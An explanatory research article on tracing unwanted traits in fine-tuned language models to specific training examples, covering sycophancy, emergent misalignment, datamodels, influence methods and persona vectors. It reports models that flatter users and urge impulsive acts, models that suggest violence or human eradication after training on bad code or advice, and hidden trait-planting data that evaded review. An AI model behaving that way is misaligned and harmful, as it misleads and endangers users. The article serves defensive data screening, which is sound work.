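# Finding fine-tuning examples that give a language model unwanted traits

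## How fine-tuning data can change a model's character

To fine-tune a language model, a developer takes one that has already learned to write by predicting vast amounts of text and trains it a little longer on hundreds or thousands of examples of the responses it should give. The aim is usually narrow, such as teaching it a house style for customer service or improving its Python. But the training adjusts the same weights (the billions of numbers that define the model) that produce everything else it writes, so the effects can spread well beyond the task. Fine-tuning has made models more flattering, more hostile or, in one experiment, enthusiastic about Ronald Reagan, even though the training examples often looked harmless. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score training examples by the traits they will induce, ideally before training.

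### Loss, gradients and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit a training response. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

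The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Fine-tuning moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next few examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes ordinary fine-tuning this way, as starting from the pretrained weights and repeatedly following the gradient. A response that the model would have given anyway has a low loss and usually a small gradient, so it barely changes the weights, while a surprising response changes them much more. These changes reflect everything about the response, so if a set of cooking answers happens to be fawning, lowering the loss means learning the fawning along with the recipes.

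Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Each layer produces a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long. Unlike the weights, activations change from one text to the next. Anyone who can run the model can record its activations without training it.

### What the training records look like

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts, using the loss above. For example, Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a common training library, gives the prompt "The sky is" with the completion "blue."

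Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Its record for the same prompt has "blue." as the chosen completion and "green." as the rejected one. A more realistic record appears in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*: a user asks how cold San Francisco is today, the preferred reply gives the forecast with a high near 20°C and a low around 14°C, and the other reply merely tells the user that it is not particularly cold. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ as

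loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its old behavior. The gradient makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model therefore learns from the difference between the two responses. Neither San Francisco reply is objectionable, and the model presumably learns from the pair to be specific.

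DPO was a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then have the language model write responses and train it to favor those that earn a high reward. Developers normally do a round of SFT before either method.

LoRA is a cheaper way to train on either kind of record, so most academic experiments on unwanted traits use it. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. The rank, which is the inner dimension B and A share, limits the changes they can represent. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide. At rank two, LoRA trains about 49,000 numbers for a square matrix of that width, instead of the matrix's own 151 million.

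### Traits, and sycophancy in particular

A trait is a disposition that a model shows across many prompts, such as gushing about poems, business plans and faulty arithmetic alike. Researchers have studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more than any other trait in ordinary training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy.

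Even under this definition, sycophancy may be more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw pretrained ("base") model through SFT and DPO to release. Every base model already favoured an answer that someone had suggested in the prompt, and favoured it more when that person was a professor. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected ("Are you sure?"), but every version with later training did. These were multiple-choice tests on models of seven or eight billion parameters, so the two behaviours may not separate as clearly in other models or tasks. Still, anyone looking for the examples that made a model sycophantic has a reason to specify which kind of sycophancy they mean, since fine-tuning data can hardly be the origin of a tendency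 the base model already had.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

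The update was trained with reinforcement learning and combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The review before launch missed the sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the test and trial results were good.

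OpenAI has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can trace the episode to particular examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only modest support in three public datasets of human preferences for the popular explanation that people reward flattery and the model learns to supply it. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Results varied widely around these averages. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. None of these datasets contains OpenAI's click data, but if only certain kinds of record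 push a model towards sycophancy, it is worth scoring records one by one.

### Emergent misalignment

The GPT-4o update trained on something close to the trait that appeared, but in emergent misalignment the training data resembles the resulting trait much less. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated the eradication of humanity.

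Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it can occur without training on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made models broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong answers were more likely to give absurd responses, which the grader counted as incoherent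 instead of misaligned.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice can easily lower the loss by amplifying a malicious or sarcastic one. The evidence for this is good but limited. The researchers who proposed this explanation found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations. Pushing the model along that direction produced misalignment, and pushing it the other way suppressed misalignment. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data imply or on the training process itself. The effect can also be easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its measured misalignment.

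Most of this work measures misalignment as a single rate, the share of answers to a few open-ended questions that a judge model rates as misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this rate reflects changes in specific behaviors. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in each of the 104 resulting models. They expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for getting worse, so a behavior that rises from 50% to 60% of answers has shifted by 0.20. The single rate tracked the average shift well but was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started the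 field, scored zero on Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination measure shifted by 0.18.

The 68% figure needs careful interpretation. Deception accounts for most of the largest disagreements, and the original models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases, so a shift of 0.20 in deception is only 6 to 11 percentage points. Each combination was also trained only once. Still, it seems safe to conclude that someone who screens data only for what drives the overall rate can miss examples that make a model deceptive without making it sound villainous.

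### Looking bad, changing the model, and teaching a trait

People often confuse three questions about training data: whether an example looks bad, whether training on it will change the model, and what the model will learn from the dataset as a whole. The answer to one often doesn't predict the answers to the others.

The appearance of fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how it will change a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, built datasets to instill a fondness for Reagan, pandas, New York or the UK, and had people and models remove anything that seemed related to the target. After training on 8,747 of the Reagan examples, the model Qwen3-14B named him as its favorite leader in 98.4% of answers, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o as a reviewer flagged anything. This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data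 that appear unrelated to it. The method did not always work, and the New York data cut the model's preference for New York from 75.8% to 3.4%. Human-written data can also have unexpected effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers induced misalignment, but the most upvoted answers to the same questions also induced some.

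Whether an example will change a model depends on the model as much as on the example. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which half the examples were labeled "misaligned", and found that examples with the same label differed in how much of the trait they produced. They also point out that a response close to what the model already writes will have little effect, however strongly it displays the trait. A character's resemblance to an AI assistant can increase the effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories took on the habits of helpful, polite characters more than those of dismissive ones, so a polite character with one bad habit might do more harm than a rude one with the same habit. The same data can also affect models very differently. Across the thirteen datasets of Domingues and colleagues, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B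 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because LoRA reached less of the second model's unusual architecture.

The effect of a dataset is not just the sum of the effects of its examples. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took three quarters. A bad answer looks the same whether 5% or 75% of the set is bad. *From Data to Behavior* treats forecasting a dataset's effect and scoring single examples as separate tasks, and attempts only the forecast. Developers can have a use for either. A forecast can justify discarding a dataset even if it doesn't identify any of the examples responsible. A ranking helps developers choose which examples to remove, but they still won't know whether the whole dataset would have had a noticeable effect.

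### What the untrained model can reveal

People can review training records without running the model. Scores based on activations require only the model from before fine-tuning. They measure how far a training response points along a direction associated with the trait, so that direction must already exist in the model, and it seems that it usually does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions for four traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant.

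Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, but this explained only 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. These figures slightly overstate how well the method can forecast misalignment, because the researchers fitted the predictor to scores from models they had already fine-tuned.

Influence functions start from a trained model and estimate how it would have differed if one example had counted for more or less. Kowal and colleagues therefore compute the gradients at the weights that training produced. Datamodels, which predict behavior from the makeup of the training set, need many fine-tuned models. A developer can use such methods to screen data before fine-tuning only by making a pilot run, which means fine-tuning a copy of the model, using the copy to score the examples, discarding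 the copy, and training the original model on the examples that remain after screening. With LoRA on a modest model, this need not take much compute. One of the runs in *From Data to Behavior* took 42 minutes on a single graphics processor. But the pilot has to resemble the real run. In most of the cases that Zhang and colleagues plotted, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so a pilot that stops early may produce a model in which the trait has barely appeared, leaving little for the method to trace.

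## Measuring a trait and testing scores by retraining

To tell whether fine-tuning has given a model a trait, a developer must measure the trait in the same way before and after. Any ranking of training examples also depends on this measurement, since a method that ranks examples by their effect on sycophancy in practice ranks them by their effect on the model's answers to one set of prompts, graded with one rubric. The most direct way to check such a ranking is to remove the top-ranked examples, train the model again and see whether the trait weakens.

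### Scoring a trait

Measuring a trait starts with a written definition and a rubric that turns it into a scale. For sycophancy, the definition should cover only inappropriate agreement, with separate scores for accepting an answer the user suggests and for abandoning a correct answer under pressure. A rubric might give 0 to a reply that clearly corrects a user's false claim, 50 to one that buries the correction in compliments, and 100 to one that endorses the claim. Domingues and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of their eight behaviors because they considered judging a reply against a named behavior a better-defined task than judging whether it is broadly misaligned.

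The test prompts should mostly come from outside the training domain. If a model trained on insecure code writes malware on request, it has learned its task, which reveals little about its character. Domingues and colleagues sorted their 3,202 test items into 15 subjects, using GPT-5 for a first pass and then checking every label by hand. For each fine-tuned model, they left out the items that shared a subject with its training data. They also sampled ten replies to each open-ended prompt, because a model that flatters users in one reply out of ten will usually show no flattery in a single sample.

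A judge model then grades the replies. Its grade is a prediction of the next token, so researchers can average all the numbers it might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking just one. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to "20", 0.2 to "40" and 0.1 to a code for refusals, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The score is then (0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 40) / 0.8 = 25. Domingues and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the refusal code gets more probability than all the numbers together. They leave refusals out when measuring sycophancy, since a model that declines to answer has neither agreed nor disagreed, but keep them when measuring dangerous content, where a refusal is the right response.

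The trait score can be the average grade or the share of replies beyond some threshold. An average is usually better for comparing training examples, since the share changes only when replies cross the threshold. With a threshold of 70 on the sycophancy rubric above, a dataset that moved every reply from 30 to 65 would seem to have had no effect.

Judge models can misread intent and react to superficial changes in wording, so people should grade a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's grades. Domingues and colleagues averaged the changes measured by two judges from different model families, but only one person checked the results. A second person would have shown how often people disagree, which limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them.

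A trait score can also change because fine-tuning has damaged the model. Domingues and colleagues grade coherence separately and discard incoherent replies. But in one model the share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 percentage points, so the scores before and after came from rather different sets of replies. They also test science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Ministral-3-14B, the model whose misalignment rose the most, lost 6.7 points on these tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good responses. The controls barely changed, which is good evidence that the bad responses caused the misalignment.

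### The retraining test

Suppose a method has ranked 5,000 training examples by how much they promote sycophancy. To test the ranking, a developer might remove the top 500, fine-tune the original model on the remaining 4,500 and measure sycophancy again. A lower score doesn't by itself show that the ranking is good, because training on less data might weaken any trait. The developer therefore needs to compare this model with a second one, trained without 500 examples chosen at random.

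Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. They used text that teaches a model about biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens they ranked highest raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

Training a model without the 500 lowest-ranked examples is also useful. This model should be more sycophantic than the one trained after random removal, because a larger share of its data promotes the trait. If removing examples from either end of the ranking weakens the trait, the method may have found examples with large effects without distinguishing those that strengthen the trait from those that weaken it.

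A related test is to train only on the highest-ranked examples. Kowal and colleagues did this with a dataset of half insecure and half secure code. Training on the full dataset gave a model an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the highest-ranked examples gave scores roughly ten times as high. This shows that a small part of a dataset can produce a much stronger trait than the full dataset does. But the highest-ranked examples presumably included little secure code, so any selection of insecure examples might have raised the score somewhat. A random sample from the insecure half would be a fairer comparison than the full dataset.

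Training is also partly random. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the order of the examples and some of the starting values differ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a predicted score f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the score that a training run actually produces, and E is the average over random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). The second part is the variance between seeds, which no method can predict from the data alone. If the trait score has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. With five seeds on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

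Results from random removals vary too. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three random selections from the same collection for *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace behavior to data. The models scored 60.9, 59.4 and 60.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model trained on data chosen by LESS, which compares gradients, scored 60.0. If they had compared LESS with only one random selection, it could have looked either mildly useful or mildly harmful.

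Removing examples can also change the number of training steps. With one pass through the data, a model trained on half the examples gets half as many updates, so it may show less of the trait regardless of which examples were removed. Training for longer on the smaller set equalizes the number of updates but shows the model each remaining example twice. Comparing against a model trained after removing the same number of random examples avoids this problem, because both models see the same number of examples equally often. This comparison can still mislead if the method tends to select long responses, since removing them takes out more text than removing random examples. Developers can account for this by matching the random examples by length.

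### Agreement with source labels

Researchers can save compute by testing a method without retraining. They mix known bad examples into ordinary data and check whether the method ranks them near the top. Jiao and colleagues did this with fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.01 or less here for a random one.

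On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the simplest methods compared the model's activations on each training example with its activations on known unsafe examples, and its score was almost perfect at 0.989. When the researchers added safe examples that looked similar to the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests, that score fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

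These results suggest that the activation and gradient methods partly match topic and style, so a developer who used them to clean a dataset could delete the refusals that keep the model safe. WildGuard doesn't take into account the model being trained, so we can't tell from its high score whether the examples it finds would have changed that model. A label test also penalizes a method for not flagging bad responses that the model would have written anyway, and for flagging good-looking responses that induce misalignment, such as the upvoted chemistry answers.

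Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, and the retrained model was safer. Their benchmark has two other parts, on choosing useful training data and on tracing facts to their sources, and no method was best at everything. The benchmark has no test for sycophancy or similar traits, so the results on toxic text are the closest available.

### Learning the scores from many retrained models

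The retraining test checks a ranking that came from some other method. With enough computing power, researchers can instead work out the ranking from the retrained models themselves. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, then fitted a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. For a trait, let f(S) be the trait score of a model trained on the subset S. A linear datamodel is then

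f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The weight wᵢ is the amount that example i adds to the score, and w₀ is the predicted score with none of the examples. The regression doesn't use the content of the examples.

To fit the weights, researchers first choose a fraction, such as half, and draw many subsets of that size at random. They train a model on each subset and record its output. With m subsets, they then look for the weights that minimize

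(1/m) Σⱼ [ w₀ + Σ wᵢ (i in Sⱼ) − f(Sⱼ) ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second, called a lasso penalty, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on relatively few examples. Researchers choose its strength, λ, by checking predictions on subsets kept out of the fit. In the original experiments, 10,000 models with the penalty gave better predictions than 300,000 models without it.

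Those experiments used small image classifiers, many of them trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the collection, at 17 seconds each. They predicted the margin by which a classifier favored the correct class for a particular test photograph. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. The weights also worked for removals that were far from random. For about half of the test photographs, the researchers could use the weights to choose fewer than 200 training photographs, or 0.4% of the collection, whose removal made classifiers give the wrong answer.

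Adding up weights works surprisingly well given how complicated neural network training is, but it may work less well for traits. A model's output on a photograph of a particular dog plausibly depends on a few similar training photographs. Sycophancy might instead come from thousands of slightly fawning replies that each contribute a little, in which case the lasso penalty could wrongly set most of their weights to zero.

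Two older measures of an example's contribution also rely on retraining. Leave-one-out influence is the score after training on everything minus the score after training on everything except example i. Computing it for 5,000 examples takes 5,001 models, or more if each training run is repeated with several seeds. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in score when example i is added to the training set, taken over every order in which the examples could be added. Quirke and colleagues point out that calculating this exactly requires training on every possible subset, which means over a million models for 20 examples.

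### Two near-duplicate examples

These measures can give very different results for the same data. Suppose a dataset contains two almost identical fawning replies, A and B. A model has a trait score of 40 if it is trained with either or both, and 0 if it is trained with neither.

Leave-one-out influence is zero for each reply, because removing one still leaves the other. The Shapley value is 20 for each, since a reply adds 40 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. A linear datamodel fitted to all four subsets without a penalty also gives each reply a weight of 20, but with an intercept of 10. The table compares the scores that each set of weights predicts. The leave-one-out predictions start from the score of the full dataset and subtract the influence of each missing reply.

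| Replies in the training set | Actual trait score | Predicted from leave-one-out | Predicted from Shapley values | Predicted by the datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| A only | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| B only | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| A and B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Leave-one-out is right in three of the four cases, but it is the least useful for screening, because a developer who relied on it would keep both replies and end up with a sycophantic model. The datamodel is off by 10 in every case, but it correctly predicts that removing both replies will lower the score by 40, though it wrongly predicts that removing only one will lower it by 20. No set of weights can get all four cases right, because B's effect depends on whether A is present.

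The size of the random subsets also affects the weights. If each reply has a probability q of being in a subset, A matters only when B is absent, so its least-squares weight is 40(1 − q). This is 36 when subsets contain 10% of the data, 20 when they contain 50% and 10 when they contain 75%. With ten near-duplicates instead of two, each weight is 40(1 − q)⁹, which is 15.5 for 10% subsets but less than 0.1 for 50% subsets. Small subsets are therefore much better for detecting redundant examples, but a model trained on a tenth of the data may never acquire the trait. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels using subsets of 10% to 75% of the data and found that different fractions were better for predicting the effects of different kinds of removal.

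### Estimating the scores with fewer models

Datamodels in their original form would take a huge amount of compute for language models. The fine-tuning run in *From Data to Behavior* took 42 minutes, and 300,000 runs of that length would occupy a graphics processor for 24 years. Most later work therefore estimates each example's contribution from one or a few trained models and retrains only to check the estimates.

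Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard check, the linear datamodeling score, in *TRAK*. They train models on random subsets of the training data and record the output of interest. For each subset, they also add up the estimated contributions of its examples. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs. It is 1 if the estimates put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. They used 100 subsets and averaged the outputs of five models on each to reduce the noise from random seeds, so a single check required training 500 models.

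Their own method, TRAK, approximates a datamodel from a handful of models. It treats a trained model as if its output were a linear function of its weights, so that each training example can be represented by a gradient. It multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to make them much shorter while roughly preserving how similar they are to one another. It can then use a standard formula for how a logistic regression changes when one example is left out:

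scores = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Here φ is the shortened gradient of the output being traced, and each row of Φ is the shortened gradient of a training example. The matrix Q multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability the model gives the correct answer, so examples the model has learned well count for less. TRAK trains several models on different random subsets of the training data, partly to cope with duplicates. It then averages the results over these models and sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and BERT, a small language model, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

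It has done less well in later tests. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that shortening the gradients too much can make influential examples indistinguishable from irrelevant ones.

Redundant data cause a bigger problem. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They then measured the share of those documents that each method found. As the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to less than 0.1. The share for EK-FAC, an approximation used in influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

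The cause Yu and colleagues identify resembles the problem with A and B. The gradient of the ordinary loss contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A model trained on a fact 50 times probably gives the crucial words a probability near 1, so they produce almost no gradient and the rest of the document outweighs them. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, a simple gradient method found 100% of the documents with these changes, up from 1%. Counting only a few tokens may help less with traits than with facts, which can take up just a couple of words, because a trait like flattery often runs through a whole reply.

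MAGIC, a 2025 method, is far more accurate by the usual measure. It goes backward through every step of a training run and calculates exactly how the final output would change if each example counted for slightly more or less. This requires fixing the random seed, so MAGIC predicts how one particular run would change, not an average run. Ilyas and Engstrom, who developed the method, fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, after removing random sets of 1% of its examples. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues later reproduced MAGIC's accuracy on GPT-2, an older model. Using 400 retrained models, they found that MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC scored 0.257.

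Calculating the scores takes about three to five times as long as training the model, and researchers have to repeat the calculation for every output they want to trace. This is less of a problem for traits, because a developer can average over many prompts and trace a single number. However, that number must have a gradient, which a judge model's grade lacks. Quirke and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the developer samples several replies to each prompt, has a judge grade them and traces the change in the weights that would make the highly graded replies more likely. Jaburi and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment. According to Quirke and colleagues, removing the data they found worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard.

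MAGIC can still miss harmful examples despite its near-perfect scores. Its predictions get worse when researchers remove 20% of the data instead of 1%, because it assumes that the effects of small changes add up. Like leave-one-out influence, it should also miss examples whose effects are redundant. If A and B are each enough to produce the trait, making B count for slightly less changes nothing while A is in the dataset. Tests that remove a random 1% of the data would hardly ever reveal this, because they remove both A and B only about once in 10,000 tries. A developer who intends to remove the top 10% of a ranking should test exactly that removal.

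### Datamodels for traits

Nobody appears to have published a datamodel for a trait such as sycophancy. The closest recent work is probably *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the training of open models using saved checkpoints and internal representations instead of a regression over retrained models. It finds that SFT gives models substantially more exposure to sycophancy, and that persona datasets tend to score higher than other SFT data. These findings help show where to look, but they don't establish how sycophantic the models would have been without those datasets.

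Fitting a small datamodel for a trait seems feasible. A developer could divide the training data into 50 groups by source or topic, train 200 models on random halves of the groups and fit one weight per group. At 42 minutes per model, this would take about six days on one graphics processor, plus the time to sample and grade the replies. The datamodel would rank groups instead of single examples, but putting near-duplicates in the same group would deal with the problem of A and B.

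The developer might save more by retraining a small model instead of the one they plan to release. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data affects models of different sizes in similar ways, which would justify this. But that may not hold for traits. The datasets that made Ministral-3-14B broadly misaligned left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged, so it would still be worth retraining the larger model at least once with the worst groups removed.

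## Screening by projection onto a trait vector

Projection scores training examples using the original model's activations, so it doesn't require retraining. A developer finds a direction in the activations that separates responses showing a trait from responses that lack it, then measures how far each training response's activations lie along that direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and called these directions persona vectors. Several groups have since rerun it with small variations.

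### Extracting the vector

The developer starts by writing pairs of opposed instructions. For sycophancy, one instruction might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other to correct the user's mistakes politely. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had a language model write five such pairs for each trait, plus 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. One question for empathy asks how the model would support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B answered each question under each of the ten instructions, giving 400 responses. Using several phrasings helps make the vector less dependent on the wording of any one instruction.

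Models don't always follow such instructions, so a judge model grades every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the eliciting instructions only if they scored above 50, and responses to the suppressing instructions only if they scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required a coherence score of at least 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of responses only if both passed. That seems wise, since otherwise the two groups may cover different questions, and the vector would partly reflect the difference in subject.

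The developer then runs the model on the remaining responses, records its activations at each layer and averages them over the tokens of each response. Using only the last token would be simpler, but *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found it weaker and less consistent for controlling a model's persona. Let a(x, y) be the average when the model reads a prompt x followed by a response y. At each layer, the trait vector is

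v = (mean of a(x, y) over responses with the trait) − (mean of a(x, y) over responses without it)

Anything the two groups have in common, such as fluent English, mostly cancels out. Developers usually divide v by its length so that a projection onto it is in the same units as the activations.

Base models need a different approach because they haven't learned to follow instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* described a character called Alex, who means to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do with a neighbor's lost wallet. It also used dialogues and stories about Alex, and a vector from any one of the three formats made the model more evil in the other two. The format of the prompts therefore doesn't seem to matter much, at least for a trait as blunt as evil.

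*Don't Blame The Preferences* extracted a sycophancy vector without generating or grading any text, using 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks for the model's view. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the letter that agrees with the user and those at the letter that disagrees. The agreeing letter was A in exactly half of the questions, because otherwise the vector might have encoded a preference for A. This method is quick, but it covers only agreement with opinions, which is a small part of sycophancy.

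### Choosing a layer and checking the vector

Extraction gives one vector per layer, and the developer has to choose one. Kowal and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues in using layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. For other models, the developer has to search for the best layer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for dozens of traits and found that the best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

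Zeng and colleagues judged layers by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes. If adding the sycophancy vector makes replies more sycophantic and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction affects the model's behavior and doesn't just correlate with the trait. The replies also have to stay coherent, because a large enough multiple will turn any model's output into nonsense. A developer should also try random vectors of the same length to check that the effect is specific to the trait vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* included this check, but Zeng and colleagues did not.

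*Don't Blame The Preferences* used steering to choose the layer. At every layer, the researchers added and subtracted the vector at three strengths and measured how much this changed the probability of the sycophantic answer on 300 new multiple-choice questions. They ignored any setting that cut the total probability of the two valid answers by more than half. For each model, they chose the layer with the widest range in the sycophantic answer's probability, which was layer 15 in SmolLM3, 13 in OLMo 3 and 12 in Tülu 3.

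Steering the models on 20 open-ended prompts gave mixed results. Adding the vector raised the average sycophancy grade from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. Subtracting it lowered OLMo 3's grade to 16.2, so the vector has some effect on that model, but I would trust screening results for OLMo 3 less than for the other two.

The best layer for steering may also not be the best one for screening. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2 and found that activations separated them most clearly at layer 18. But removing the relevant directions at that layer barely changed the output, while removing them several layers later caused about 80 times as much disruption. Only a retraining test can show which layer best predicts the effects of training.

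### Scoring the training examples

With a vector in hand, the developer can score each training example in two ways:

raw projection = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

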